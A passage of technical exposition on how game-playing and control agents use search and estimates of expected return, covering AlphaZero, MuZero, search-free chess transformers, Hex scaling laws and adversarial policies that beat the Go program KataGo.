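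A fielder who knows only the optical acceleration can't be sure that a ball is out of reach until they are running at top speed and the acceleration is still not zero. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, tested whether people wait that long. Six volunteers tried to catch tennis balls fired towards them from 20 m away, some of them impossible to reach, and called "no" as soon as they thought a ball was uncatchable. In the 218 trials analysed, they called after 1.4 seconds on average, when they were running at 46% of their top speed. Some were standing still when they called. The runner had exceeded 90% of top speed before calling in only two of these trials.

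So people can judge whether a catch is possible, and they can't be using the optical rule to do it. Postma and colleagues don't know what information people use. The estimates in the predictive model would be enough. A fielder could divide the distance to the landing place by the time remaining to get the required speed, then compare that with their own top speed. Allowing for error in both speeds turns the comparison into a probability of success, which is the expected return of going for the catch.

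Judging whether the ball can be caught matters because a player who can't reach it does better to let it bounce and field it cleanly, which requires a different run. If catching were the only option, the rule alone would be enough, as the simple policy is in Feng and Zhong's circuit environment.

Fielders may still steer by the optical rule alone and use a separate estimate of whether they can reach the ball only to decide when to give up. A weighted vest would help to test that estimate, because it lowers a runner's top speed without changing the ball's flight. If fielders wearing one gave up sooner on the same balls, before the extra weight had slowed them, their decision would depend on whether they expected to reach the ball.

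## Measuring what tree search adds to a trained network

A fielder can reach the ball by following a simple rule because the ball's angle provides enough information. Nobody knows a rule that simple for Go. The programs that first beat top professionals searched possible continuations before each move, using explicit estimates of who would win. An experimenter can remove that search and measure how much worse the program plays. The result is hard to interpret because the remaining network learned from earlier searches.

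### Looking ahead without visiting every state

Value iteration computes a value for every state, but a controller about to act needs only the values of its available actions, which depend on the states it might soon reach. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) uses this fact to prove that a planner can act near-optimally. The planner has a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. It tries each of the k actions C times from the current state, then does the same from every resulting state, to a depth of H steps.

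The planner then works backwards from the bottom of the tree, where states get a value of 0. Each action's Q is its reward plus gamma times the average value of its C sampled next states, and a state's value is its largest Q. At the top, the planner takes the action with the largest Q.

The amount of computation is proportional to (kC)^H, which doesn't depend on the number of states in the environment. C doesn't need to grow with that number because the planner uses only the average value of the next states. If an action could lead to any of a million equally likely states with values between 0 and 1, a sample of 1,000 would miss nearly all of them but would usually estimate the average to within about 0.03.

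The exponent H is the number of steps after which discounted rewards barely matter. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a gamma of 0.9 and an allowed loss of 1 out of a possible 10, the formulas in the proof give H = 79 and a C of about 55 billion. The tree would have around 10^870 states. Kearns and colleagues also proved that any planner with only a simulator needs a number of calls that grows exponentially with H in the worst case. In their example, every state in a tree has two branches and one randomly chosen leaf holds the reward, so finding that leaf takes on the order of 2^H calls. The theorem applies to planning from scratch. It doesn't show that good control requires search, because a controller that already knew the path to the reward could follow it without searching.

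The planner is also a policy, as Kearns and colleagues point out, and its description can be short even when the environment is infinite. Explicit estimates of return are therefore one way to achieve near-optimal control in an enormous environment. The method needs prior knowledge to be practical. Kearns and colleagues suggest replacing the zeros at the bottom of the tree with estimated values, which AlphaZero gets from a neural network.

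### One simulation in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. For each position, its network outputs a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win), along with a probability for each move, called the prior. The prior is a first guess made without lookahead.

The program improves on this guess with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree by one position per simulation. For each move a in a position s, the tree stores the prior P, the number of visits N, and Q, the average of all evaluations made below that move so far. AlphaZero's search procedure comes from AlphaGo Zero, and Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in detail in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

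A simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

The sum counts the visits to all moves in that position, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. The second term favours moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks as a move is visited more, so the choice depends increasingly on Q. The values change sign at the opponent's turns because the two players have opposite goals.

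When the simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the program adds it and runs the network once. It stores the network's priors on the new position's moves, each of which starts with zero visits. Then it updates every move the simulation took, adding one visit and averaging the network's value v into the move's Q. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move it played, which took about 0.4 seconds per move.

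After searching, the program plays the move with the most visits in matches. In training it usually picks moves with probabilities based on their visits, for variety. The network learns to match its prior to the proportions of visits and its v to the eventual result. Researchers call this loop expert iteration, because the network imitates a search that plays better than the network alone (*Finding the Time to Think*, 2026).

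### A search that overrules the prior

Suppose a player can either capture a piece or make a quiet move, and the network gives the capture a prior of 0.8 and the quiet move 0.2. The network values the position after the capture at +0.1 for the player, but at −0.6 after the opponent's strong reply. All later evaluations below the capture are also −0.6, and every evaluation below the quiet move is +0.3. With c = 1, the first seven simulations go as follows.

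| Simulation | Score of capture | Score of quiet move | Move explored | Value sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | capture (tie, higher prior) | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.200 | capture | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.127 | 0.283 | quiet move | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.212 | 0.473 | quiet move | +0.3 |
| 5 | 0.283 | 0.433 | quiet move | +0.3 |
| 6 | 0.346 | 0.412 | quiet move | +0.3 |
| 7 | 0.403 | 0.398 | capture | −0.6 |

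The second simulation finds the opponent's reply and lowers Q for the capture from 0.1 to −0.25. After ten simulations, the quiet move has seven visits and a Q of 0.3, and the capture has three visits and a Q of −0.37. The program plays the quiet move. After 100 simulations, the quiet move would have 91 visits and the capture would have 9.

With a budget of two simulations, the program would have played the capture. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) makes the related point that, in training, searches with few simulations teach the network little when they mostly repeat its initial preference.

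### Where the program computes expected return

If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, with no discount, v estimates expected return. In a game without draws, a v of 0.3 corresponds to a 65% chance of winning. Q also estimates return, averaged over the continuations the search has examined.

As in AlphaGo, these estimates determine the program's choices. If we changed the −0.6 in the example to +0.6, all ten simulations would explore the capture and the program would play it. The search can therefore correct the prior only if the network evaluates the later positions well enough.

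AlphaGo Zero uses the absolute level of expected return to decide when to resign, though choosing between moves doesn't require it. It resigns if its value estimates for the current position and for the best move are both below a threshold. DeepMind set the threshold so that the program could have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned.

### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to know which position follows a move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which removes this requirement. One network turns observations into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third produces a prior and a value from any hidden state. The search runs as before, but entirely on hidden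 states.

Rewards can now arrive along the way, so the search adds them up. For a path of l steps, the quantity it averages into Q for the first move is, in the notation of Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *OptionZero*, equivalent to

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(l−1) r_l + γ^l v

Each r is a predicted reward, and v is the predicted value of the last hidden state.

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the three networks together to predict rewards, values and the search's choices up to five steps ahead. The training does not require a hidden state to match the real board, or even to contain enough information to reconstruct it. MuZero therefore has a model specialised in predicting return, which may discard the facts about the environment that Richens and colleagues would test with their questions about many goals.

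MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

### AlphaGo Zero without its search

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by becoming "its own teacher" (DeepMind, 2017). Silver and colleagues entered it in a tournament with earlier programs and a player that used only AlphaGo Zero's network, at five seconds per move. The network-only player chose the move with the highest prior probability, without lookahead.

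The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, and the network alone had 3,055. Under the Elo formula, a gap of 200 points corresponds to an expected score of about 75%, and this gap of 2,130 points corresponds to odds of around 200,000 to 1. Nobody played enough games to check those odds, and the figure depends on the formula holding across the whole range.

The network was still strong without search. AlphaGo Fan, which used search and beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144. On those ratings, the network would score about 37% against it.

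The network-only player used neither the search tree nor the value estimate v, so the 2,130-point gap includes whatever the program would gain by evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the best. We can't tell from these ratings how much of the gap comes from that one-move comparison and how much from searching deeper.

The network was also trained as part of a program that used search. DeepMind replaced the network that generated the training games only when a new one, playing with search, won more than 55% of its games. It never selected networks for how well they played without search, so the rating of 3,055 probably understates what a network of that size could achieve alone.

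### Search for learning, for acting or for both

MuZero's results were the first sign that the benefit of search depends on the game. In Go, its search matched AlphaZero's, which used the real rules, even at 10 seconds per move, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training. In the Atari games, performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network's prior. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the raw policy "has learned to internalise the benefits of search".

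Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea by switching off different uses of search in MuZero. MuZero can use search to set the targets the network learns to imitate, to choose the moves that generate training data, and to choose moves in the final test. They ran each version ten times on each of eight tasks. The table gives the full program's median scores, and the last column shows which use of search helped more during training.

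| Task | Simulations per move | Score of full MuZero | More helpful in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) | 50 | 620 | choosing moves |
| Cheetah (running) | 50 | 886 | setting targets |
| Humanoid (standing) | 50 | 788 | choosing moves |
| Hero (Atari) | 50 | 29,917 | choosing moves |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 50 | 45,347 | choosing moves |
| Minipacman (a small maze game) | 10 | 310 | choosing moves |
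| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 25 | 97% solved | setting targets |
| Go on a 9×9 board | 150 | 72% won against the program Pachi | setting targets |

To combine results across tasks, scores were scaled so that a random network got 0% and full MuZero got 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead when setting targets, and otherwise followed the network's prior, reached a median of 46.7%. Using full search to set the targets raised this to 68.5%, and using it only to choose training moves raised it to 66.7%. Using it for both gave 90.3%, still with no search in the final test. Search in the final test therefore added a median of about 10 points, and it made a large difference only in Acrobot and 9×9 Go.

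Even the weakest version used a learned model and value function to compare actions one step ahead, much as a controller with a Q-function does. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of looking further ahead, but does not test training without estimates of return.

Deep search often wasn't needed in training either. Trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. In the final test, running 625 simulations instead of the usual number lowered the median score by 4.7 points, possibly because errors in the learned model build up along longer paths. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator raised the median score by only about 2 points.

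Another test replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of its prior. Performance dropped sharply, even with the real simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five steps of this search can evaluate each action once and pick the best. This did much worse than following the prior. Hamrick and colleagues think the values are unreliable for actions the policy rarely takes, because training seldom visits the states they lead to. A network can therefore choose well from its prior even when choosing directly by its values would give poor results.

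Minipacman agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes were also tested on new ones. Search with the learned model improved performance slightly up to 125 simulations and reduced it beyond that. Search with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but even with it, agents performed far worse than those trained directly on the new mazes. An accurate model only partly compensates for priors and values that don't suit a new environment.

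### Newer comparisons

Work on simulated robots has found a larger role for search when choosing each action. In *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, Goh, Yang and Luan (2026) studied TD-MPC2, a controller that samples 512 short action sequences at each step, scores each by its predicted rewards plus a learned Q-value at the end of the sequence, and refines the best. According to *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026), this means predicting about 9,200 hidden states per action.

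Goh and colleagues compared the full planner with two policies that don't plan. One is part of TD-MPC2 and learns to choose actions with a high Q. They trained the other to copy the planner's actions. The table shows average return for DMControl, a set of simulated movement tasks, and success rates in per cent for the other three sets.

| Tasks | Planner | Policy trained on Q | Policy copied from planner |
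|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl | 820 | 560 | 623 |
| Meta-World (handling objects) | 84 | 82 | 87 |
| MyoSuite (simulated muscles) | 40 | 18 | 35 |
| ManiSkill2 (handling objects) | 65 | 48 | 19 |

Removing TD-MPC2's planner reduced return by about a third on DMControl and by almost nothing on Meta-World. The ManiSkill2 results have margins of error of about 40 to 55 points, too wide to support a ranking. In the cases where Hamrick and colleagues found little benefit from search in the final test, the policy had learned from search throughout training. TD-MPC2's policy never learns from its planner, which may account for some of the difference. A policy trained to copy the planner did better on DMControl but still lost about a quarter of the return.

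Part of that loss comes from unfamiliar states. Goh and colleagues built a version that uses the copied policy by default and plans only when the current state looks unlike those the policy usually visits. On DMControl it planned at 18% of steps and reached 785, recovering about four-fifths of the loss. When they added noise, pushes and changes in gravity, the copied policy lost 35% of its return and the planner lost 25%. But on MyoSuite, planning at every tenth step regardless of the state matched the full planner, so the benefit of planning isn't always concentrated in unfamiliar states.

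In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) trained a program on small versions of chess and shogi, 9×9 Go, Hex and Othello without using search during training. It learned up to four times as efficiently as existing methods. Instead of using search to estimate Q, the expected return from a move, they trained a network to output Q for every move and shifted the policy towards moves with a high Q. Search is therefore not needed to produce training targets in these games, but the program still learned from explicit estimates of return.

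### What the network inherits

In the capture example, ten simulations gave the quiet move 70% of the visits. Suppose the network then learns to give it a prior of 0.7. Without search, it plays the quiet move in a single pass, and the choice is right because an earlier search found the opponent's reply and received a value of −0.6. The program evaluated outcomes during training and stored the resulting preference, so someone who tested only the finished network could wrongly conclude that its good play did not depend on evaluating them.

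The test also can't show whether the finished network still evaluates outcomes internally. AlphaGo Zero's network computes v and the priors from the same layers, so an estimate of return can by design be decoded from those layers, even when the player doesn't use it. Silver and colleagues found that sharing the layers raised the program's rating by about 600 points but made move predictions slightly less accurate. The priors may depend on information about who is winning, as in an actor that shares layers with its critic.

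A comparison with and without search therefore mixes the help that search gives during play with what the network has learned from search during training. Hamrick and colleagues' figures for MuZero give a rough idea of the size of each effect. More search in training raised the median score of the network alone from 46.7% to 90.3%, a gain about four times as large as the gain from adding search in the final test.

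Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, separated the effect of one search component during training from its effect during testing. They gave AlphaZero-style programs a hand-written module that adjusts the priors at the current position to favour urgent moves, such as blocking an opponent's line in Gomoku (five in a row). They trained programs with and without the module, tested them with it on or off, and measured how often each program found a necessary defence.

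| Game | Trained without, module off | Trained with, module off | Trained with, module on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku, 9×9 | 13.8% | 26.3% | 100% |
| Go, 19×19 | 0.6% | 33.8% | 99.6% |

The difference between the first and last columns includes the module's contribution, so it overstates the network's own. With the module off, the network kept about 13 of the 86 points in Gomoku and 33 of the 99 in Go. In a separate Gomoku test on one training run, the advantage was 17.3 points for defences like those in training and 1.3 points for shapes absent from training. The network had learned particular patterns, whereas the module applied a rule that worked on nearly all of the new shapes.

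The networks were small and had little training. Every test ran 32 simulations per move, so Li and colleagues removed the module but kept the search. The same design would work for search as a whole, by training networks with and without search and then testing each with and without it.

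## Measuring how far a network can go without search

Researchers have tested the same chess networks in three ways, so chess ratings, unlike AlphaGo Zero's, can separate the benefit of comparing the available moves from the benefit of looking deeper. A policy player runs the network once and makes the move with the highest prior. A value player runs it on the position after each legal move and picks the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest value. The full program uses the network in a search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) entered all three players in one tournament, for both AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method.

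| Network | Policy player | Value player | Search, 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Comparing moves one step ahead accounts for 215 of the 693 points between AlphaZero's policy player and its full search, and for 126 of the 566 points in the same gap for Leela. So roughly 70 to 80% of the benefit of search in chess comes from looking more than one move ahead.

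### Predicting an engine's evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own search-free players. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading engine that searches, evaluate every legal move in every position for a twentieth of a second. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion action-values for about 530 million positions. Stockfish scores positions in hundredths of a pawn, and a standard formula converts the score to a chance of winning:

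win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × score))

An advantage of one pawn becomes 59%, and three pawns become 75%.

The players are transformers, the type of network used in language models, with 9, 136 or 270 million parameters. The network receives a position and a legal move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 equal bands between 0% and 100%. Averaging over the bands gives an estimate of Q. The program runs the network on each legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest estimate. It therefore uses estimates of return by construction, although it never evaluates a later position.

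The largest network reached a rating of 2,895 in 174 blitz games against people on Lichess. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and AlphaZero with 400 simulations solved 95.6%. Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions occur in the training data, so memorised positions can't explain the network's puzzle score. In the tournament with other programs, it was rated 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data.

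In small networks with the same number of parameters, puzzle accuracy rose from 55% with two layers to 80% with eight and 81% with 16, then fell slightly with 32. This fits the theoretical results on networks with few layers.

The estimates cause trouble in positions that are already won. Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced mate as 100%, so the estimates don't favour a mate in three over a mate in five. The program has no record of its earlier moves, and it can switch between winning plans until the game is drawn or it blunders. A discount would separate the two mates, since at a gamma of 0.99 per move they would be worth 0.98 and 0.96. For games on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues instead had the program play Stockfish's choice whenever the five best moves all had estimates above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed. The program therefore earned its 2,895 rating with some help from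 search in winning positions.

### Training on values or on moves

Ruoss and colleagues compared three training targets using their smallest network. One version learned action-values as above. Another learned state-values, the chance of winning from a position, and played as a value player. The third was trained only to predict Stockfish's best move in each position, without any information about winning chances. The table gives ratings relative to the third version.

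| Training target | Labels from the same games | Same number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Action-values | +492 | +252 |
| State-values | +257 | +264 |
| Best moves only | 0 | 0 |

The same games supply about 30 times as many action-values as state-values, because each position has an action-value for every legal move. With 40 million labels each, the two value-based versions were equally strong, and both were about 250 points better than the version trained only on moves.

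The value-based versions had two advantages besides estimating return, so their better results may not show that strong play needs such estimates. They ran the network about 30 times per move, while the version trained on moves ran it once. Their labels also contained more information. A best-move label is the same whether the second-best move is almost as good or loses the queen, so training penalises a harmless mistake as heavily as a fatal one. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that a network trained on the engine's full distribution over moves would largely close the gap.

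How the value labels are written also matters. If the label for a position is just "band 64", training treats a prediction of band 65 as no better than one of band 1. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) spreads each label over neighbouring bands in a bell curve. With the paper's usual setting, a value in the middle of band 64 gives about 50% of the weight to that band, 23% to each neighbour and 2% to each of the next two. This raised the 270-million-parameter network's accuracy on chess puzzles from slightly above that of AlphaZero's network without search to nearly that of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. The test measured only puzzle accuracy, so it doesn't show how many rating points the change is worth. Ruoss and colleagues use the same labels in their main experiments.

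### Leela's policy players

The Leela networks come close to Ruoss and colleagues' proposed test, because their policies learn from the share of visits that a search gave to each move. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained Leela-CF, a 191-million-parameter transformer, on self-play games in which an earlier Leela searched 600 positions per move. They rated it on the same scale as the ChessBench players and compared it with an older convolutional Leela network, which combines information from neighbouring squares.

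| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved | Billion operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF, policy | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Leela-CF, value | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| ChessBench 270 million, value | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Older Leela network, policy | 2,096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Older Leela network, value | 2,168 | 92.5% | 249 |

The policy player chooses a move in a single pass without comparing expected returns. It outrated the 270-million-parameter network, which compares them for every move, by 75 points while using about a fiftieth of the computation. That margin is small given errors of about 37 points on each rating, but it is enough to show that a player can be strong without using search or an explicit estimate of expected return. Within each Leela network, the value player is still stronger than the policy player, by 92 and 72 points.

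Network design matters more here than the choice between policy and value. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that in a convolutional network, information about a piece in one corner needs at least seven steps to reach the opposite corner, although a bishop can cross the board in one move. A transformer can connect any two squares in a single layer. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) found that transformers also need a flexible way to represent how squares relate to each other, and its largest network had already reached 2,347 as a policy player. Better designs can therefore replace some search without extra computation per move.

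None of this shows that the policy was learned without estimates of return. Like AlphaGo Zero's network, Leela-CF learned from a search that used values, and its policy shares most of its layers with a value output.

### Exchanging training for search

Measuring how much training a network needs to play well without search requires many networks and preferably a game in which perfect play is known. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, the smallest with a single unit and the largest with eight layers of 1,024 units, and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. Every pair of snapshots for a board size played 1,024 games. He set the rating of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards, to 0, so weaker players have negative ratings.

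Between the levels of random and perfect play, the best rating for a given amount of training rose in a straight line:

rating = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × b − 4,400

On a 9×9 board, training with 10^15 arithmetic operations gives a rating of −620, 10^16 give −110, and about 1.6 × 10^16 are enough for perfect play. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplies the training needed for perfect play by seven.

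All these players searched 64 positions per move, in training and in the rating games. Jones then took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied the search in the rating games from 1 position to 512. For a fixed rating, ten times as much training replaced about fifteen times as much search. Since log₁₀ 15 is about 1.18, players of equal strength satisfy

S × T^1.18 = constant

where T is the computation spent on training and S is the computation spent on search for each move. The constant is larger for stronger play.

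A player with 10^15 operations of training and a 64-position search has a rating of −620. If we train the same network ten times longer, it needs only 64/15, or about 4, positions to play equally well. With 34 times the training, it needs only one position, since 34^1.18 ≈ 64, so it just follows its policy. If some of the extra training went into a larger network, each evaluation would take more computation and the number of positions would have to fall further.

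Although the rate appears to favor training, training a network takes vastly more computation than searching for a single move. One of Jones's networks that reached perfect play on this board needs about 500,000 operations per evaluation, so a 64-position search takes about 32 million. Eliminating that search in the example takes another 3.3 × 10^16 operations of training, about as many as searching for a billion moves. Search makes more sense for someone who wants to play a few thousand games, while someone running a program for millions of users might prefer to train. Jones had expected to need much less computation during play than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He explains that search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network on the whole range of positions it might meet.

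Other board games follow similar laws with different slopes. In 2022, Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros trained AlphaZero-style players on Connect Four and Pentago. Doubling the training computation, and using the best network size for it, multiplied a player's odds of winning by about 1.5 in both games, compared with about 2.4 in Hex. They also found that the best network size grows with training computation, and that earlier game programs, including AlphaZero, had networks much too small for the computation used to train them. In later work they found games in which enlarging the network stopped helping or made play worse. These tended to be games where endgame positions are unusually common in the training data, and the larger networks fitted them at the expense of more important early positions.

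### Whether training can make search unnecessary

Jones's results suggest that a network can reach a fixed standard of play on a 9×9 Hex board without search, because more training could replace search until only a single position was evaluated. But search also helps a better-trained network, until it plays perfectly. In chess, Leela-CF was 278 points stronger than the older network when choosing moves directly from the policy, without search. It also made the full engine more than 100 points stronger, and Leela with transformer networks won three major computer tournaments that included Stockfish. Better training narrowed the gap between the network and the engine, but most of the gap remained.

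Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tested whether imitating a search had left the policy weaker than it needed to be. They took a released Leela transformer that closely matches Leela-CF and trained it further through self-play without search, rewarding only game results. Training used the network's value output as a critic, but the finished player followed its policy. The best version gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8. The true gain is probably smaller, since this version was the best of many settings.

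Their analysis of individual positions suggests why the gain was small. In 71% of the puzzle positions that the original network got wrong, the right move was already its second choice, and further training promoted some of these moves to first place. Further training never fixed a position where the original policy gave the right move a probability below 5%, because a player that learns from its own games rarely tries such moves. A search can find them by examining the positions that follow.

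The same paper shows that the network's accuracy falls as the calculation gets deeper. The original network solved 99.9% of positions with a forced mate in one move, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. It has the same number of layers however long the mate is, and further training raised its accuracy on mate in four only to about 81%. A larger network might still succeed, but the training it needs may rise steeply. In Hex, the training needed increases sevenfold with each step in board size, so perfect play on the common 11×11 board would take about 50 times as much training as on a 9×9 board if the formula still holds there.

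The strongest search-free player on the ChessBench scale is Leela-CF, rated 2,466 when it chooses moves by value. An earlier Leela with 400 simulations was rated 2,858, and Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per move was rated 2,935. By the Elo formula, Leela-CF would score about 6% against Stockfish at that time limit. Tournament engines search for much longer. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that a public list rated Stockfish 3,652 and Leela 3,444 in April 2026, but that list has its own scale, so its ratings can't be compared directly with the others.

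Some newer programs are hard to classify as searching or not searching. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a network that builds up a prediction of future play over several passes before choosing its move. No separate program compares the continuations, but the extra passes give the network more steps of calculation than a single pass would.

### What a rating leaves out

The 270-million-parameter network was rated 2,895 against people but 2,299 against programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Programs don't resign lost positions as people do, so the network's difficulty with finishing games hurts it more against them. People and programs seldom play each other, so their rating scales may have drifted apart. Programs also exploit tactical mistakes more reliably, and most of the network's losses to them came from a single blunder in the game.

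Ruoss and colleagues described the rating of 2,895 as grandmaster level, which drew criticism. In the discussion of *Skepticism about DeepMind's grandmaster level chess*, one of the researchers replied that the program had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the label for such networks because nearly all the evidence from games against people comes from online blitz, where opponents have little time to calculate. Nobody has tested these networks at the slow pace of traditional tournaments.

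A network with a high rating can also have serious weaknesses, because the rating averages over the positions that arise in ordinary games. Puzzle scores have a related problem, since every puzzle contains a winning move and most positions in a game don't. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of their Leela network directly on puzzle solutions, its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points.

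Changing only the starting position exposes more of the weakness. Chess960 has almost the same rules as ordinary chess, but the pieces on the back row start in a random order. Against programs, the 9-million-parameter ChessBench network had a blitz rating of 2,054 in ordinary chess and 1,539 in Chess960. Lichess rates the two games separately, so part of the difference may come from the opponents. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the 270-million-parameter network also drops towards amateur level. Both networks choose the move with the highest estimated return, so their estimates must rank moves much less accurately from unfamiliar starting positions.

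## Testing play in positions unlike the training games: attacks on Go programs

Chess960 produces unfamiliar positions by chance, but an opponent can also find the kinds of position that a program evaluates least accurately and steer every game towards them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such opponents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo follows AlphaZero's method, so it explicitly estimates expected return and uses those estimates to search before every move. It still lost nearly every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

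### The cyclic attack

Two players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a Go board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, which removes its stones from the board. At the end, players score the points they occupy or surround, so losing a large group usually means losing the game.

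In the cyclic attack, the attacker places a few stones that look lost. The program surrounds them with a ring of its own stones, which the attacker then slowly surrounds from outside. The program could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the ring's last liberties. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the attacker began the trap at move 20, and KataGo could have escaped with a simple move at any point until move 189. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that the program still predicts a win with high confidence many moves after its position is beyond saving.

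David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that information about a group spreads through the network from stone to stone, and that the network can't detect when the information has returned to where it started. If the group forms a ring, the network would then count its liberties several times and rate it as very safe. KataGo also receives liberty counts from a separate hand-written routine, so a simple miscount is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

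Wang and colleagues showed that the ring shape itself causes the error. They changed the colour of one stone in a position from a real game, which broke the ring but left every group's liberties and prospects the same. This changed the score by at most one point and didn't affect the best next moves, but many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two positions very differently.

### Training an opponent to find the weakness

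The attacking program, or adversary, also combines a network with a search, but its network has only 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40. It learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. Whenever its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it ran KataGo's network and drew a move from the prior. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its parameters. The adversary started from random parameters and would have lost every game to the full program, so Wang and colleagues first matched it with weak early versions of KataGo. As its results improved, they moved it to stronger versions and then to versions with more search.

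The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it beat KataGo's network without search in 99.9% of games. It won by getting KataGo to pass at the wrong moment. A game ends when both players pass, and the adversary passed in reply when it was ahead on points. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, although its value output after its last move always put its chance of winning above 99.5%.

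A small search is enough to prevent this mistake, and the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo once KataGo used 32 visits per move. The opponent refutes the mistaken pass with a single move, which is to pass as well. If the search tries both passes, the simulated game ends, and the search uses the true result instead of the network's estimate.

Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while its moves could still affect the result, and trained a second adversary against the modified program. This adversary discovered the cyclic attack, and its training used 14% as much computation as KataGo's. It ranked among novices on a public server, and one of the researchers, an amateur, beat it. Its wins against KataGo therefore come from exploiting one specific weakness, not from general skill.

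### Win rates with more search

The table shows how often the cyclic adversary beat the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022, without the passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

KataGo's network without search plays at the level of a weak professional, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move. At ten million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, while the adversary used 600 visits per move. The 82% and 72% win rates come from 50 games each, so their margins of error are more than ten points and the drop between them may be due to chance. The overall decline in the adversary's win rate is clearer, and the network without search was the easiest to beat.

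The decline might have come from the adversary's weaker predictions rather than from KataGo judging rings better. The adversary modelled KataGo as a player without search, so it predicted KataGo's moves less accurately as the search grew. To rule this out, a Go expert on the team picked ten positions from games KataGo had lost, each at its last chance to win. KataGo then chose a move in each position with different numbers of visits. It found a winning move in none of them at 1,600 visits, in five at 50,000 and in eight at 500,000, so search does improve its judgement of these positions.

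These positions came from games against an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final version learned to set deeper traps. The researchers took five positions from games it won against KataGo playing with a million visits, and KataGo chose a losing move in all five when given a billion visits for each.

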